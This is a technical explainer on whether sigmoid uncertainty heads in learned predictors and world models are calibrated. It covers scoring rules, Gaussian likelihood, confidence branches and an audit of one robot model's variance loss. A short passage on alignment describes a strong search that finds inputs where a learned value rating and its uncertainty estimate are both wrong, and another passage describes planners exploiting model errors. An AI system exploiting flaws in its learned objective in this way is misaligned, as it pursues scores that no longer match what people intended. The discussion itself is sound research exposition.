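# Sigmoid uncertainty heads: whether learned estimates of prediction error are calibrated, and how they are checked

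## What is an uncertainty head, and what does calibrated mean?

An uncertainty head is an extra output of a predictive model that estimates how wrong the model's main prediction may be. In a neural network, a head is the final layer or few layers that turn the network's internal features into one particular output. *Uncertainty Quantification*, NVIDIA's guide to its software for physics models, explains that an uncertainty head is useful because an ordinary network returns a prediction for any input, and a bad prediction looks no different from a good one. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, described a widely used version, a single network whose head splits to give both a value and a variance.

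Some uncertainty heads end in a sigmoid, the function 1/(1+exp(−z)), which turns any number z (the logit) into a value between 0 and 1. Whether that value is a probability depends on what the designers trained the head to match and how well the training worked.

### One output, three meanings

For example, a model might receive the position and speed of a small cart on a straight track, along with the push its motor is about to give, and predict where the cart will be a tenth of a second later. Suppose the model predicts 1.40 m, and its second output has a logit of −1.39, which the sigmoid turns into 0.2. If the cart is actually at 1.43 m, the prediction missed by 3 cm.

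The 0.2 could be a probability, meaning a 20% chance that the prediction misses by more than 5 cm. It could also be the expected size of the miss. If the designers put errors on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is a miss of 20 cm or more, then 0.2 is an expected miss of about 4 cm. Or it could be only a score for ranking predictions, which places this one between those that score 0.1 and 0.3.

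| Symbol | Meaning | In the cart example |
|---|---|---|
| e | the actual error, as a distance | 3 cm |
| t | the error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| ε | the threshold above which an error counts as large | 5 cm |
| q | the stated probability that e exceeds ε | 0.2, a 20% chance of a large error |
| u | the stated size of t | 0.2, or about 4 cm |
| σ | the stated standard deviation of the error | in centimetres, from a different kind of head |
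| h | the horizon, the number of steps predicted ahead | 1 |

(Many papers also write σ for the sigmoid function. Here it is always a standard deviation.)

q and u can differ a good deal on the same cases, though they are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1 that rise as predictions get worse. If every prediction misses by exactly 4 cm, the correct u is 0.2, but the correct q is 0 because no miss is above 5 cm. If eight predictions in ten miss by 1 cm and the other two by 6 cm, the correct q is 0.2, but the average miss is 2 cm, so the correct u is 0.1. A planner that must keep the cart 5 cm away from a wall needs q, while an engineer who wants to know the average miss needs u.

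If we assume a shape for the error distribution, we can convert one measure of expected error into the others. For example, if errors follow a Gaussian centred on the prediction, a standard deviation of 3.9 cm implies a 20% chance of missing by more than 5 cm and an average miss of 3.1 cm. This conversion fails when large errors are more common than they would be under a Gaussian.

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a sigmoid head of the probability kind to a model that generates video of a robot arm from the arm's commands. For each element of the model's compressed representation of the video, the head estimates the probability that the error is at most ε, which is 1 − q in the notation above. One version fixes ε before training, and another takes it as an input, so the same head can be used with both strict and loose thresholds.

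### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated and observed values. For a stated probability the definition is

P(e > ε | q) = q.

If the head is calibrated, one in five of the cases where it gave 0.2 should have an error above 5 cm. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same idea for classifiers: of ten predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, eight should be correct. Checking q = 0.2 therefore requires a group of cases, because the cart's single miss of 3 cm can neither confirm nor refute it.

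For a stated size, the corresponding definition is

E[t | u] = u,

so that among all cases with u = 0.2, the scaled error should average 0.2. Individual errors may still scatter widely around that average.

A stated standard deviation, σ, describes a whole spread of errors, so it needs a different check. The usual one is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) gives the common definition, roughly that an x percent interval around the predicted mean should contain x percent of the true values. For a Gaussian, about 68% should fall within one σ of the mean, and 95% within 1.96σ.

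An uncertainty head can have the right coverage over a whole data set and still be miscalibrated on parts of it. If its 68% intervals contain every outcome on one half of the track and 36% of outcomes on the other, the average is 68% and the head passes the coverage check. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, constructed an extreme case in which a forecaster draws the width of its distributions at random, independently of the input and the outcome, and still gets the right coverage at every level. They proposed a stricter condition, E[e² | σ²] = σ², which requires the mean squared error to match the stated variance among cases with the same σ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, similarly distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all inputs, from conditional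 coverage, which must hold for (almost) every input. Their reason is that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, and an average over all patients does not give her that.

A biased model can still satisfy the stricter condition of Levi and colleagues. If the cart model always predicts 3 cm too far to the right, a constant σ of 3 cm satisfies the condition exactly. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* counts this as a defect, since a model's errors can be treated as variance. This is less clearly a defect in an uncertainty head, which is meant to estimate how wrong the prediction is, including any constant bias. Still, anyone who noticed the bias would do better to correct the prediction.

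A pure score cannot be calibrated, because there is no observed frequency or distance that its values should equal. Squaring every score, or dividing every score by ten, keeps the cases in the same order, so 0.2 and 0.04 would serve equally well for the same prediction. An engineer with data on actual errors can work out which frequency goes with which score, but this produces a new output, a q, and only that output can be calibrated or miscalibrated.

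### Ranking and informativeness

Ranking means putting cases in the right order from least to most wrong. Calibration and ranking can come apart in both directions. Let half of the cart's track be smooth, with large errors in 5% of cases, and half rough, with large errors in 35%. Over the whole track the rate is 20%. Three heads might then give these values of q:

| Head | Smooth half | Rough half | Calibrated? | Ranks the halves? |
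|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes | no |
| Matched | 0.05 | 0.35 | yes | yes |
| Shrunken | 0.01 | 0.07 | no | yes |

The constant head meets the definition of calibration but is useless for telling cases apart. Levi and colleagues make the same point about σ, showing that a forecaster can get a calibration error of zero by giving every prediction the same well-chosen standard deviation. They therefore report both the calibration error and how much the stated standard deviations vary between cases. NVIDIA's guide uses sharpness, which is the average stated standard deviation. According to the guide, if two models are equally calibrated, the one with the lower average is more useful because its narrower intervals rule out more values.

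The shrunken head has the opposite fault. Its values are a fifth of what they should be, so a planner set to stop whenever q exceeds 0.1 would never stop, even on the rough half. A measure that depends only on the order of the values would not detect this.

A published model of a four-legged robot shows this second pattern strongly. Its uncertainty estimate is the spread between five heads' predictions. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) found that, at 100 steps ahead, this spread had a rank correlation of +0.90 with the actual error, where 1 is a perfect ordering. But one standard deviation covered 4.6% of outcomes instead of 68%, so the estimate ranked errors well while being poorly calibrated. These figures come from simulated recordings of one robot with one gait, and the model may have trained on the same recordings, so they are not a held-out test.

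### Noise and ignorance

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but only the second question can be settled in advance, by checking a dictionary. On the cart's rough track, identical pushes may move the cart to slightly different places because of loose gravel, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A stretch of track missing from the training data adds epistemic uncertainty, which data from that stretch would reduce.

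The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the model can measure. *JUCAL* (2026), which is about calibrating both kinds together, notes that extra measurements can reduce uncertainty that otherwise counts as irreducible. A camera pointed at the gravel might make part of the scatter predictable. Some data have no randomness at all. NVIDIA's guide gives the example of steady airflow simulations, where one shape always yields the same result. A noise output trained on such data still learns the part of the error that the main prediction can't represent.

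Researchers also use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) found that researchers had defined epistemic uncertainty in terms of densities, information and variances, and argued that two words cannot cover all the distinct quantities people use them for. It seems best to treat the terms as rough labels for causes of error. The definitions of calibration above do not depend on these terms, because they compare a stated value with e regardless of what caused e.

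A sigmoid head can output q = 0.2 when its training data included ten thousand similar pushes, a fifth of which went badly wrong, or when it included almost no relevant data. A single output between 0 and 1 cannot also show how uncertain the estimate itself is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman repeat an example of this distinction from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or quite unsure about her estimate of 20%.

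### World models, planners and rollouts

The cart model is a small world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, name three properties that distinguish world models from other predictors: their predictions depend on the chosen action, they can run for many steps, and their predictions are used to make a decision. A procedure called a planner often makes that decision by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

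*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) describes a typical planner for a simulated robot that crosses a 10 m by 10 m arena with twelve obstacles. The planner generates 50 candidate sequences of ten actions, runs the learned model through each, and scores each sequence by how far from the goal it ends, with an optional penalty for risk. Each decision therefore involves 500 predicted steps, and the planner chooses before seeing the true outcome of any of them.

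A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each one is the input to the next, and its length is the horizon, h. The robot model that Singh audited works at 50 steps a second, and its designers run it for 100 steps, or two seconds, when they train a walking controller inside it. Small errors can grow over a rollout because each prediction builds on the last. Suppose the cart model adds half a centimetre of error in the same direction at every step. The chance of missing by more than 5 cm is then zero at h = 1 and one at h = 11, where the error has reached 5.5 cm. A value of q therefore means little without a stated horizon, and good calibration at one step does not show that the estimates are calibrated at 100 steps.

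Whether a head is calibrated also depends on the set of cases. If the cart spends all its time on the rough half of the track, the constant head's 0.20 is too low, although the head hasn't changed. The matched head stays calibrated. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use, and it can be hard to spot. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, point out that a familiar state and a familiar action can form an unfamiliar combination. For example, the cart's training data might contain gentle pushes at high speed and hard pushes from a standstill, but no hard push at high speed.

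Planners can cause such shifts themselves. A planner looks for actions with good predicted results, and some results look good only because the model is wrong about them. Zidan and colleagues describe this as a persistent weakness of learned models, since a controller may come to exploit the model's errors when long rollouts drift away from the real environment. The model's predictions are then worse on the cases the planner selects than on the average case used to check the head.

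### Why people want the estimates

The most obvious reason to estimate uncertainty is that most predictions aren't checked before someone relies on them. Kendall and Gal cite the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in May 2016, in which the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a high stated uncertainty might have led to a better decision. That is true only if the system has an alternative to acting on a doubtful prediction, such as braking. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the source of the uncertainty may not matter when a decision is forced, but that knowing it is useful to a system that can refuse, delay or gather more information. Levi and colleagues mention a more routine use in the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, which requires a variance for each measurement to weigh it against earlier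 ones. Engineers also use uncertainty to choose which new data to collect.

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have another use in mind for uncertainty estimates. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* considers a system that learns a concept, such as a rating of how good a situation is for people, and then searches for situations that rate highly. The search may reach situations where the concept no longer means what it did in training. An uncertainty estimate could mark the concept's "domain of validity", much as it could mark the stretches of track where the cart model holds.

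The post's author doubts that existing methods supply this. Calibration applies to outputs that can be compared with true answers, and nobody has a set of true answers about human values. A strong search may also find inputs for which both the rating and the uncertainty estimate are wrong, and the author expects this problem to be worst when both come from the same output. The cart is an easier case because someone can always measure where it went.

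## How does a predictor learn to output its own uncertainty?

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a number called the loss. The choice of loss determines what the head's output means. Two heads with the same inputs and the same sigmoid will settle on different values if their losses are lowest at different outputs. To find which values a loss produces, we can imagine an ideal head with unlimited data and enough flexibility to output the best value for every input. The best value for an input is the one with the lowest average loss over the possible outcomes for that input.

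Suppose that, for one kind of push on one stretch of track, the cart model misses by 1 cm eight times in ten and by 6 cm the other two times. Four common losses lead to four different outputs:

| Target | Loss | Ideal output | On this stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the miss exceeds 5 cm | cross-entropy or Brier score | probability of a large miss | q = 0.2 |
| size of the miss, scaled to 0–1 | squared error | average scaled miss | u = 0.1, or 2 cm |
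| which of two cases has the larger miss | ranking loss | place in an order | no fixed value |
| the cart's position | Gaussian likelihood | mean squared miss | σ² = 8 cm², so σ = 2.8 cm |

Real heads have limited data and imperfect training, so they only approximate these values.

### Predicting whether the error is large

Let b = 1 if a training case missed by more than ε, and b = 0 if it did not. Cross-entropy is −log q when b = 1 and −log(1 − q) when b = 0, so it grows without limit as q approaches the wrong answer. If large misses occur at a true rate r for some input, the average loss there is

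−r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in q is (q − r)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = r. The Brier score, (q − b)², averages r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q². This average has a slope of 2(q − r), so it is also lowest at q = r. Both losses are therefore proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. The head in Mei and colleagues' robot-video model is trained this way, since its target is whether the error stays within ε.

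Some reasonable-looking losses are not proper. The absolute difference |q − b| has an average of r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q, which is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is always at q = 0 or q = 1. With r = 0.35, the lowest point is q = 0, so a head that minimized this loss perfectly would report no chance of a large error on track where 35% of predictions have one.

Proper scoring rules also give lower losses to heads that separate easy cases from hard ones. On the half-smooth, half-rough track, the average cross-entropy is 0.42 for the matched head, 0.50 for the constant head and 0.61 for the shrunken head. Training on cross-entropy would therefore move the weights away from the constant and shrunken heads. The head can learn to separate the two halves only if its inputs indicate which half the cart is on. Without that information, the constant head's 0.50 is the lowest loss available.

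### Predicting the size of the error

A threshold discards detail, because misses of 5.1 cm and 19 cm get the same label. The designers could instead train the head on the scaled error t with the loss (u − t)². Among cases with the same input, the average of this loss is

(u − E[t])² + Var(t).

The head cannot change the variance of t, so its best output is the conditional mean, u = E[t], which is what calibration requires. If the loss were |u − t|, the best output would be the median. For the stretch in the table, the median is 1 cm, which does not reflect the two 6 cm misses.

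*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) describes a general version called loss prediction, in which the head predicts the main model's loss on each case. The method carries over between tasks because every deep network trains on some loss, and that loss already defines how wrong a prediction is. The output is in the units of the main loss. If the cart model trains on squared error in centimetres, the ideal output on the stretch in the table is 8. A sigmoid only outputs values between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid head would need a rescaled target.

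Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, wanted such a head for choosing which unlabelled images to send to human annotators. They trained the head and the main model together, and found that squared error did not work. The main model's losses shrink as it improves, so the head spent its training following the overall decline and did not learn which images were harder than others. They therefore compared images in pairs. If image i has the larger loss of the two, the head's loss is

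max(0, ξ − (û_i − û_j)),

where û is the head's output and ξ is a fixed margin, which they set to 1. The loss is zero once the harder image's output is higher by at least the margin.

Adding 10 to every output leaves this loss unchanged, so the output has no fixed relation to the size of the error. That suits Yoo and Kweon's purpose, because annotators label the images with the highest predicted losses, and only their order matters. Kirchhof and colleagues adopted the same loss so that people could later adapt the head to tasks whose losses are on a different scale. They acknowledge in a footnote that a scale-free output is also uncalibrated.

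When errors are noisy, even the order of the scores may not be the one a planner needs. For example, a model might always miss by 3 cm on one stretch of track, while on another it misses by 1 cm four times in five and by 20 cm otherwise. The second stretch has the larger average miss, 4.8 cm, but the first has the larger miss in four out of five comparisons. If the training data contained only these two kinds of case, scoring the first stretch as worse would minimize the ranking loss. A planner that must account for rare, large errors would need the opposite order.

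### The true-class-probability head

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a sigmoid head to predict a classifier's true-class probability, the probability it gave to the correct class. This is a finer target than whether the prediction was right or wrong. The usual measure of a classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class, which is often high even when the classifier is wrong. The true-class probability tends to be low in those cases. If it is above 1/2, the classifier chose the correct class. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the classifier chose a wrong one. Between these values, either is possible.

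The true-class probability is unknown for a new image because computing it requires the correct label. Corbière and colleagues therefore trained a small five-layer network, ending in a sigmoid, to predict it from the classifier's internal features. They used squared error as the training loss. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on the same design, reports that making this network deeper did not improve its performance.

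Squared error leads to a conditional mean, as derived above, so the ideal output is the average probability the classifier assigns to the true class among images with the same features. This differs from the chance that the classifier is right. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns 0.9 to its preferred class and is right 70% of the time. The ideal output is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the classifier were calibrated and assigned 0.7 instead, it would still be right 70% of the time, but the ideal output would fall to 0.58. The ideal output approaches 0.70 only as the probability assigned to the preferred class approaches 1.

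Corbière and colleagues mainly wanted to separate right answers from wrong ones, so this mismatch matters less to them than it would for a planner that uses the number as a probability. They also tried a ranking loss and cross-entropy on a right-or-wrong label, which in the ideal case would have given the probability that an answer is right. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a thesis that describes the same head, suggests that training on the true-class probability helps when errors are scarce. A classifier that gets 99% of its training images right provides only one error per hundred images to learn from, but every image has a true-class probability.

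### Gaussian likelihood

A model that predicts a quantity, such as the cart's position, can learn a spread without a separate error target. The network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and for an outcome y the loss is, up to a constant,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

This is the negative log-likelihood of y under a Gaussian. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues call it the de facto standard in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), and cite Nix and Weigend (1994) and Kendall and Gal among its users. The variance usually comes from a function with no upper limit, because a variance can exceed 1.

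If M is the mean squared error for a given input, the average loss is ½ log σ² + M/(2σ²). A small σ² makes the second term large when the prediction is wrong, and a large σ² increases the first term. The loss is lowest at σ² = M, which is the stricter condition of Levi and colleagues. Since M includes any constant bias in the prediction, an ideal σ does too.

The result σ² = M holds whether or not the errors are Gaussian, but how many outcomes an interval covers depends on the shape of the error distribution. On the stretch in the table, σ is 2.8 cm, so an interval of one σ either side of the prediction contains the eight 1 cm errors but not the two 6 cm errors. It covers 80% of outcomes, rather than the 68% expected for Gaussian errors, even though the head is ideal.

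Seitzer and colleagues found that training can stall far from this ideal. They trained a network to fit a simple sine wave with very little noise. With ordinary squared error, the network reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian likelihood it still fitted part of the wave badly after ten million.

The cause lies in the gradient, which determines how far each training case moves the network's weights. The gradient for the mean is (μ − y)/σ². Suppose the cart model misses by 1 cm on smooth track and by 6 cm on rough track, and its σ matches these errors. The smooth case then has a gradient of 1/1 = 1, and the rough case 6/36, or about 0.17. Under squared error the gradients would be 1 and 6. The likelihood therefore gives the least weight to the cases with the most room for improvement, and the imbalance grows as predictions on the easy cases improve and their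 σ shrinks. σ can then match the actual errors quite well, even though those errors are larger than they need to be.

Giving noisy data less weight can help. If gravel makes the rough track truly unpredictable, a network gains little by trying to fit each bounce. But the loss cannot separate noise from a pattern the network has yet to learn. In a data set of sliding objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected cases were the most important ones, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

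Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by σ to the power 2β, treating that factor as a constant during training. With β = 0 this is the ordinary likelihood, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would under squared error. They generally got the best trade-off between accuracy and likelihood at β = 0.5, where the two cart cases would have equal gradients. The ideal variance for each input is still M.

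### A confidence branch that trades hints for a penalty

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a sigmoid output without any error target. They added a branch to an image classifier that outputs a confidence c, which should be near 1 when the classifier can get the answer right. During training, they mix the correct answer into the prediction:

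p′ = c p + (1 − c) y.

Here p is the probability the classifier gives to a class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The classifier's loss uses p′ instead of p, so a low c reduces the loss by revealing part of the answer. A penalty of −λ log c is added to the loss to stop the network from always setting c to 0. The paper compares this to a student who can ask for hints in a test but loses a few marks for each one.

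For the correct class, p′ = 1 − c(1 − p), and the total loss is

−log(1 − c(1 − p)) − λ log c.

Setting its slope in c to zero gives (1 − p)/(1 − c(1 − p)) = λ/c, and therefore

c = λ/((1 + λ)(1 − p)),

with a cap at 1. The best confidence depends on the penalty as well as on p:

| True-class probability p | Best c at λ = 0.1 | Best c at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
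| 0.7 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1 |

If images belong equally often to either of two classes and the classifier gives 0.5 to each, it will be wrong half the time, but c will be 0.18 or 0.67 depending on the penalty. The value of c therefore can't be read as a frequency of error. It is more reliable for ranking cases, because c rises with p until it reaches its cap of 1, where all cases tie.

The formula also explains why c often drifted to 1 for every image as DeVries and Taylor trained their classifiers. Once p exceeds 1/(1 + λ), the best c is 1, and a classifier that fits its training images well will pass that threshold on nearly all of them. To counter this, they set a budget for the average of −log c. After each update, they raise λ if the average is above the budget and lower it if it is below.

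This keeps the values of c spread out but makes them depend on another setting, the budget. If the average of −log c settles at a budget of 0.3, the geometric mean of c is about 0.74, however often the classifier is wrong. A budget of 1.0 would lower it to 0.37. DeVries and Taylor found that budgets between 0.1 and 1.0 made little difference to how well c identified images unlike the training data. That task depends mostly on the order of the c values, so it would not reveal a problem with the values themselves.

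The hints can also slow the classifier's learning. At the best c, the gradient for an image with p = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 is about a ninetieth of what it would be without a hint, so the classifier learns very little from the images it gets most wrong. This resembles the problem with the Gaussian likelihood. DeVries and Taylor noticed that the network sometimes relied on hints instead of learning difficult distinctions, and they fixed this by giving hints on only half of each batch. They also distorted the training images heavily, because the confidence branch has nothing to learn from if the classifier makes no mistakes in training.

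### A variance head whose best output is zero

The model of a four-legged robot that Singh audited also has a variance head, but its loss produces a quite different result. *Robotic World Model* (2025) introduced the original version, RWM, a recurrent network that predicts a robot's motion from its recent states and actions. Its designers tested it in simulation and used it to train controllers for two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1.

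*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) introduces the follow-up, now known as RWM-U, which is designed to train a controller from recorded data alone, without a physics simulator or further trials on the robot. The model takes 32 past steps as input and trains on its own predictions for the next eight. Five heads share one recurrent trunk, and each outputs a mean and a variance for the robot's next state. The spread between the five means is the ensemble disagreement. Li and colleagues multiply it by a weight and subtract the result from the controller's training reward.

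Li and colleagues write that the learned variance "captures aleatoric uncertainty effectively". It stayed low in their tests, which they took as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, traced the low value to the loss in the released code. That loss draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and takes its squared distance from the true outcome. If n is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, the sample is μ + σn, and the average loss is

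E[(μ + σn − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ².

The cross term disappears because n averages zero. The remaining loss is lowest at σ = 0, for any data and any μ. If the mean misses by 3 cm, the average loss is 9 with σ = 0 and 18 with σ = 3 cm, even though 3 cm describes the error more accurately. Unlike the sampled loss, the Gaussian likelihood divides the squared miss by σ², which avoids this problem by heavily penalizing a σ near zero.

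Singh tested the derivation on synthetic data with known noise that varied 25-fold across the inputs. Under the released loss, the head's σ was 22 times smaller than the true noise and did not vary with it. The released code also contains a Gaussian likelihood option that its designers had not used, and with that option the ratio of σ to the true noise was 0.98. In training runs on the robot data, the lower and upper limits on σ both fell steadily under the released loss and rose under the likelihood. The final σ in these runs therefore depends on the length of training as well as on the data.

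In the trained network that Li and colleagues released, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error one step ahead (95% interval 915 to 3,110). This figure comes from 20 recordings and, like Singh's other figures for this network, is not from a held-out test. The low σ is poor evidence that the environment has little randomness, because this loss would also push σ down in a noisy environment.

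Switching to the likelihood loss improved calibration but did not fix it. Singh compared a rebuilt model under the two losses on four held-out recordings. For predictions one step ahead, 12% of outcomes fell within one σ of the prediction with the released loss and 43% with the likelihood, against a target of 68%. In a longer audit, Singh reports that the likelihood-trained σ was almost the same for every input, so it gave little indication of which predictions were more reliable.

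Singh's paper is a single-author preprint on one robot. Anyone can check its derivation against the code, but the measured ratios might not carry over to other models. It is also unclear exactly how Li and colleagues trained the released checkpoint. Singh calculated that σ would need at least 45,737 training iterations to fall as far as it had, but Li and colleagues' paper gives 2,500. Its first author explained that the released code is several revisions removed from the original setup. The practical damage to RWM-U may be small, because the code discards the variance and only the disagreement affects the controller. The mistake also seems uncommon. Singh inspected 13 public repositories related to the same head design and found one that offers this loss as an option.

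### Training the head with the predictor or after it

An uncertainty head usually shares most of its network with the main prediction, so the head's loss can also change the predictor. Suppose the cart model's prediction is off by 3 cm and the head estimates an error of 4 cm. Training can reduce the difference by lowering the head's estimate or by increasing the prediction's error to 4 cm.

A stop-gradient rules out the second route. It passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when training calculates how to adjust the weights. Loss prediction normally applies a stop-gradient to its target, the measured error.

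The head's loss can still change the shared features. Kirchhof and colleagues found that the two tasks' gradients conflicted and degraded the features that the classifier relied on. Earlier versions of the method dealt with this by stopping training early. Kirchhof and colleagues instead placed a second stop-gradient between the shared features and the head, so that the head could use the features without changing them. The share of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class rose by 0.065, while the quality of the uncertainty ranking changed by 0.021 ± 0.030, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

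Once the head has no influence on the predictor, designers can train the predictor first, freeze its weights and store its features for every training image. Kirchhof and colleagues report that this made training up to 180 times faster, and cut the time for one large model from 18 days to under two and a half hours on a single processor. Freezing the predictor also removes the difficulty Yoo and Kweon had with squared error, because its losses no longer shrink while the head learns.

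The drawback is that the head can use only the information the predictor has kept. If gravel scatters the cart equally in both directions, knowing about the gravel doesn't improve the predicted position, so the cart model may drop it from its features. A head on the frozen features then couldn't tell rough track from smooth, and could do no better than output 0.20 everywhere. To get around this, Corbière and colleagues first train the head on the frozen classifier, then give it a separate copy of the feature layers and continue training that copy, which leaves the original classifier's predictions unchanged.

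## Why can a sigmoid output differ from the actual error?

A sigmoid suits a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a miss above 5 cm. The size of a physical error has no upper limit, so the cart model can miss by 3 cm or by 3 m, and errors in a world model's compressed representation have no upper limit either. To make a sigmoid head output the size of an error, designers must first scale, clip or squash the error into the sigmoid's range, which can distort it. The output can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the sigmoid. For example, any head will give values that are too low if the errors it learned from were too small.

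### Fitting an unlimited error into a limited range

Clipping replaces every error above a cap with the cap. The cart's scaled error t is clipped this way, since t = 1 stands for any miss of 20 cm or more. Suppose that on one stretch of track the model misses by 10 cm half the time and by 60 cm the other half, an average of 35 cm. In units of 20 cm these errors are 0.5 and 3, and clipping reduces the 3 to 1. An ideal head therefore outputs the average of 0.5 and 1, u = 0.75, which an engineer would convert to an expected miss of 15 cm instead of 35 cm.

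This head is calibrated by the earlier definition, because t averages 0.75 among these cases. The mistake is reading u as a distance. Clipping can also put cases in the wrong order. A stretch where the model always misses by 16 cm gets u = 0.8, which is higher than the 0.75 for the stretch where the error averages 35 cm.

A higher cap reduces the distortion but puts ordinary errors close together near zero. With a cap of 3 m, errors of 1 cm and 6 cm become 0.003 and 0.02.

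Squashing passes the error through a curve instead of capping it, for example t = e/(1 + e), with e in centimetres, which approaches 1 for large errors. Different errors keep different values of t, but converting the mean of t back to centimetres does not generally give the mean error. If errors of 0 and 9 cm are equally likely, t is 0 or 0.9, with a mean of 0.45. Converting 0.45 back with e = t/(1 − t) gives 0.82 cm, although the mean error is 4.5 cm. Because the curve flattens as e grows, the converted value is below the true mean whenever the errors vary. A stretch where the error is always 1 cm has t = 0.5, so it looks worse than the one that averages 4.5 cm.

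The size of the distortion depends on the scale c in the more general curve t = e/(c + e). For the same two errors, the converted value is 3.0 cm when c = 9 cm and 4.3 cm when c = 90 cm. But with c = 90 cm, the 9 cm miss has a target of only 0.09.

Squashing keeps errors in the same order, so the probability of exceeding a threshold stays the same when the threshold is squashed too. With c = 1 cm, an error exceeds 5 cm exactly when t exceeds 5/6, so both events have the same probability. The median error likewise maps to the median of t, so a head trained on the absolute difference |u − t| would give a value that converts back to the median error.

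A designer might instead divide each error by the largest one in its training batch, the small group of cases used for one update. The unit then changes from batch to batch. A 3 cm miss has a target of 0.5 if the worst miss in the batch is 6 cm, and 0.05 if it is 60 cm. Suppose one case in a hundred misses by 60 cm, and the worst miss is otherwise 6 cm. In batches of 32, the average target for a 3 cm miss is about 0.38. In batches of 512, which almost always include a 60 cm miss, it is about 0.05. The ideal output therefore depends on the batch size, which has nothing to do with the cart. Dividing by the largest error also hides progress, because all the targets stay the same if every error shrinks tenfold during training.

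### Slow learning at the ends of the sigmoid

A sigmoid's slope at an output of u is u(1 − u), which is at most 0.25 and close to zero when u is near 0 or 1 (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). Training adjusts the logit, so this slope multiplies the loss's gradient with respect to u.

With squared error, the gradient on the logit is 2(u − t)u(1 − u). With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss has u(1 − u) in its denominator, which cancels the sigmoid's slope and leaves u − t. The table gives the size of the gradient when the target is 1:

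| Output u | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The squared-error gradient is largest at u = 1/3. Below that, the head learns more slowly the more wrong it is. With a step size of 1 on the logit, training repeatedly on this one case would raise the output from 0.01 to 0.5 in 6 steps with cross-entropy and about 60 with squared error.

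*Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) reports that the slowdown also appears in more complex networks trained on squared error. *Hebbian-Descent* (2019) gives faster convergence as the usual reason for pairing sigmoid outputs with cross-entropy, and cites 1989 work on the cancellation.

Corbière and colleagues train their true-class-probability head on squared error, and it is vulnerable to this problem because most of its targets are close to 1. If the head outputs 0.99 for an image with a target of 0.1, the gradient at the sigmoid's input is only about 0.018, although such images are the most important ones for training the head.

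Saturation slows learning without changing the ideal output, so a head with enough training would still reach it. Designers can also avoid most of the problem by replacing squared error with cross-entropy. For a fractional target t, the cross-entropy loss is −t log u − (1 − t) log(1 − u), and its average is lowest at u = E[t], as with squared error. A head that estimates the size of an error can therefore use cross-entropy without changing what its output means.

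### Learning from errors that are too small

A predictor usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, because training fits its weights to that data. When Singh rebuilt the model of the four-legged robot, its relative error one step ahead was 0.075 on the eight recordings used for training and 0.12 on two held-out recordings. A head that matched the training errors perfectly would underestimate the held-out errors by more than a third.

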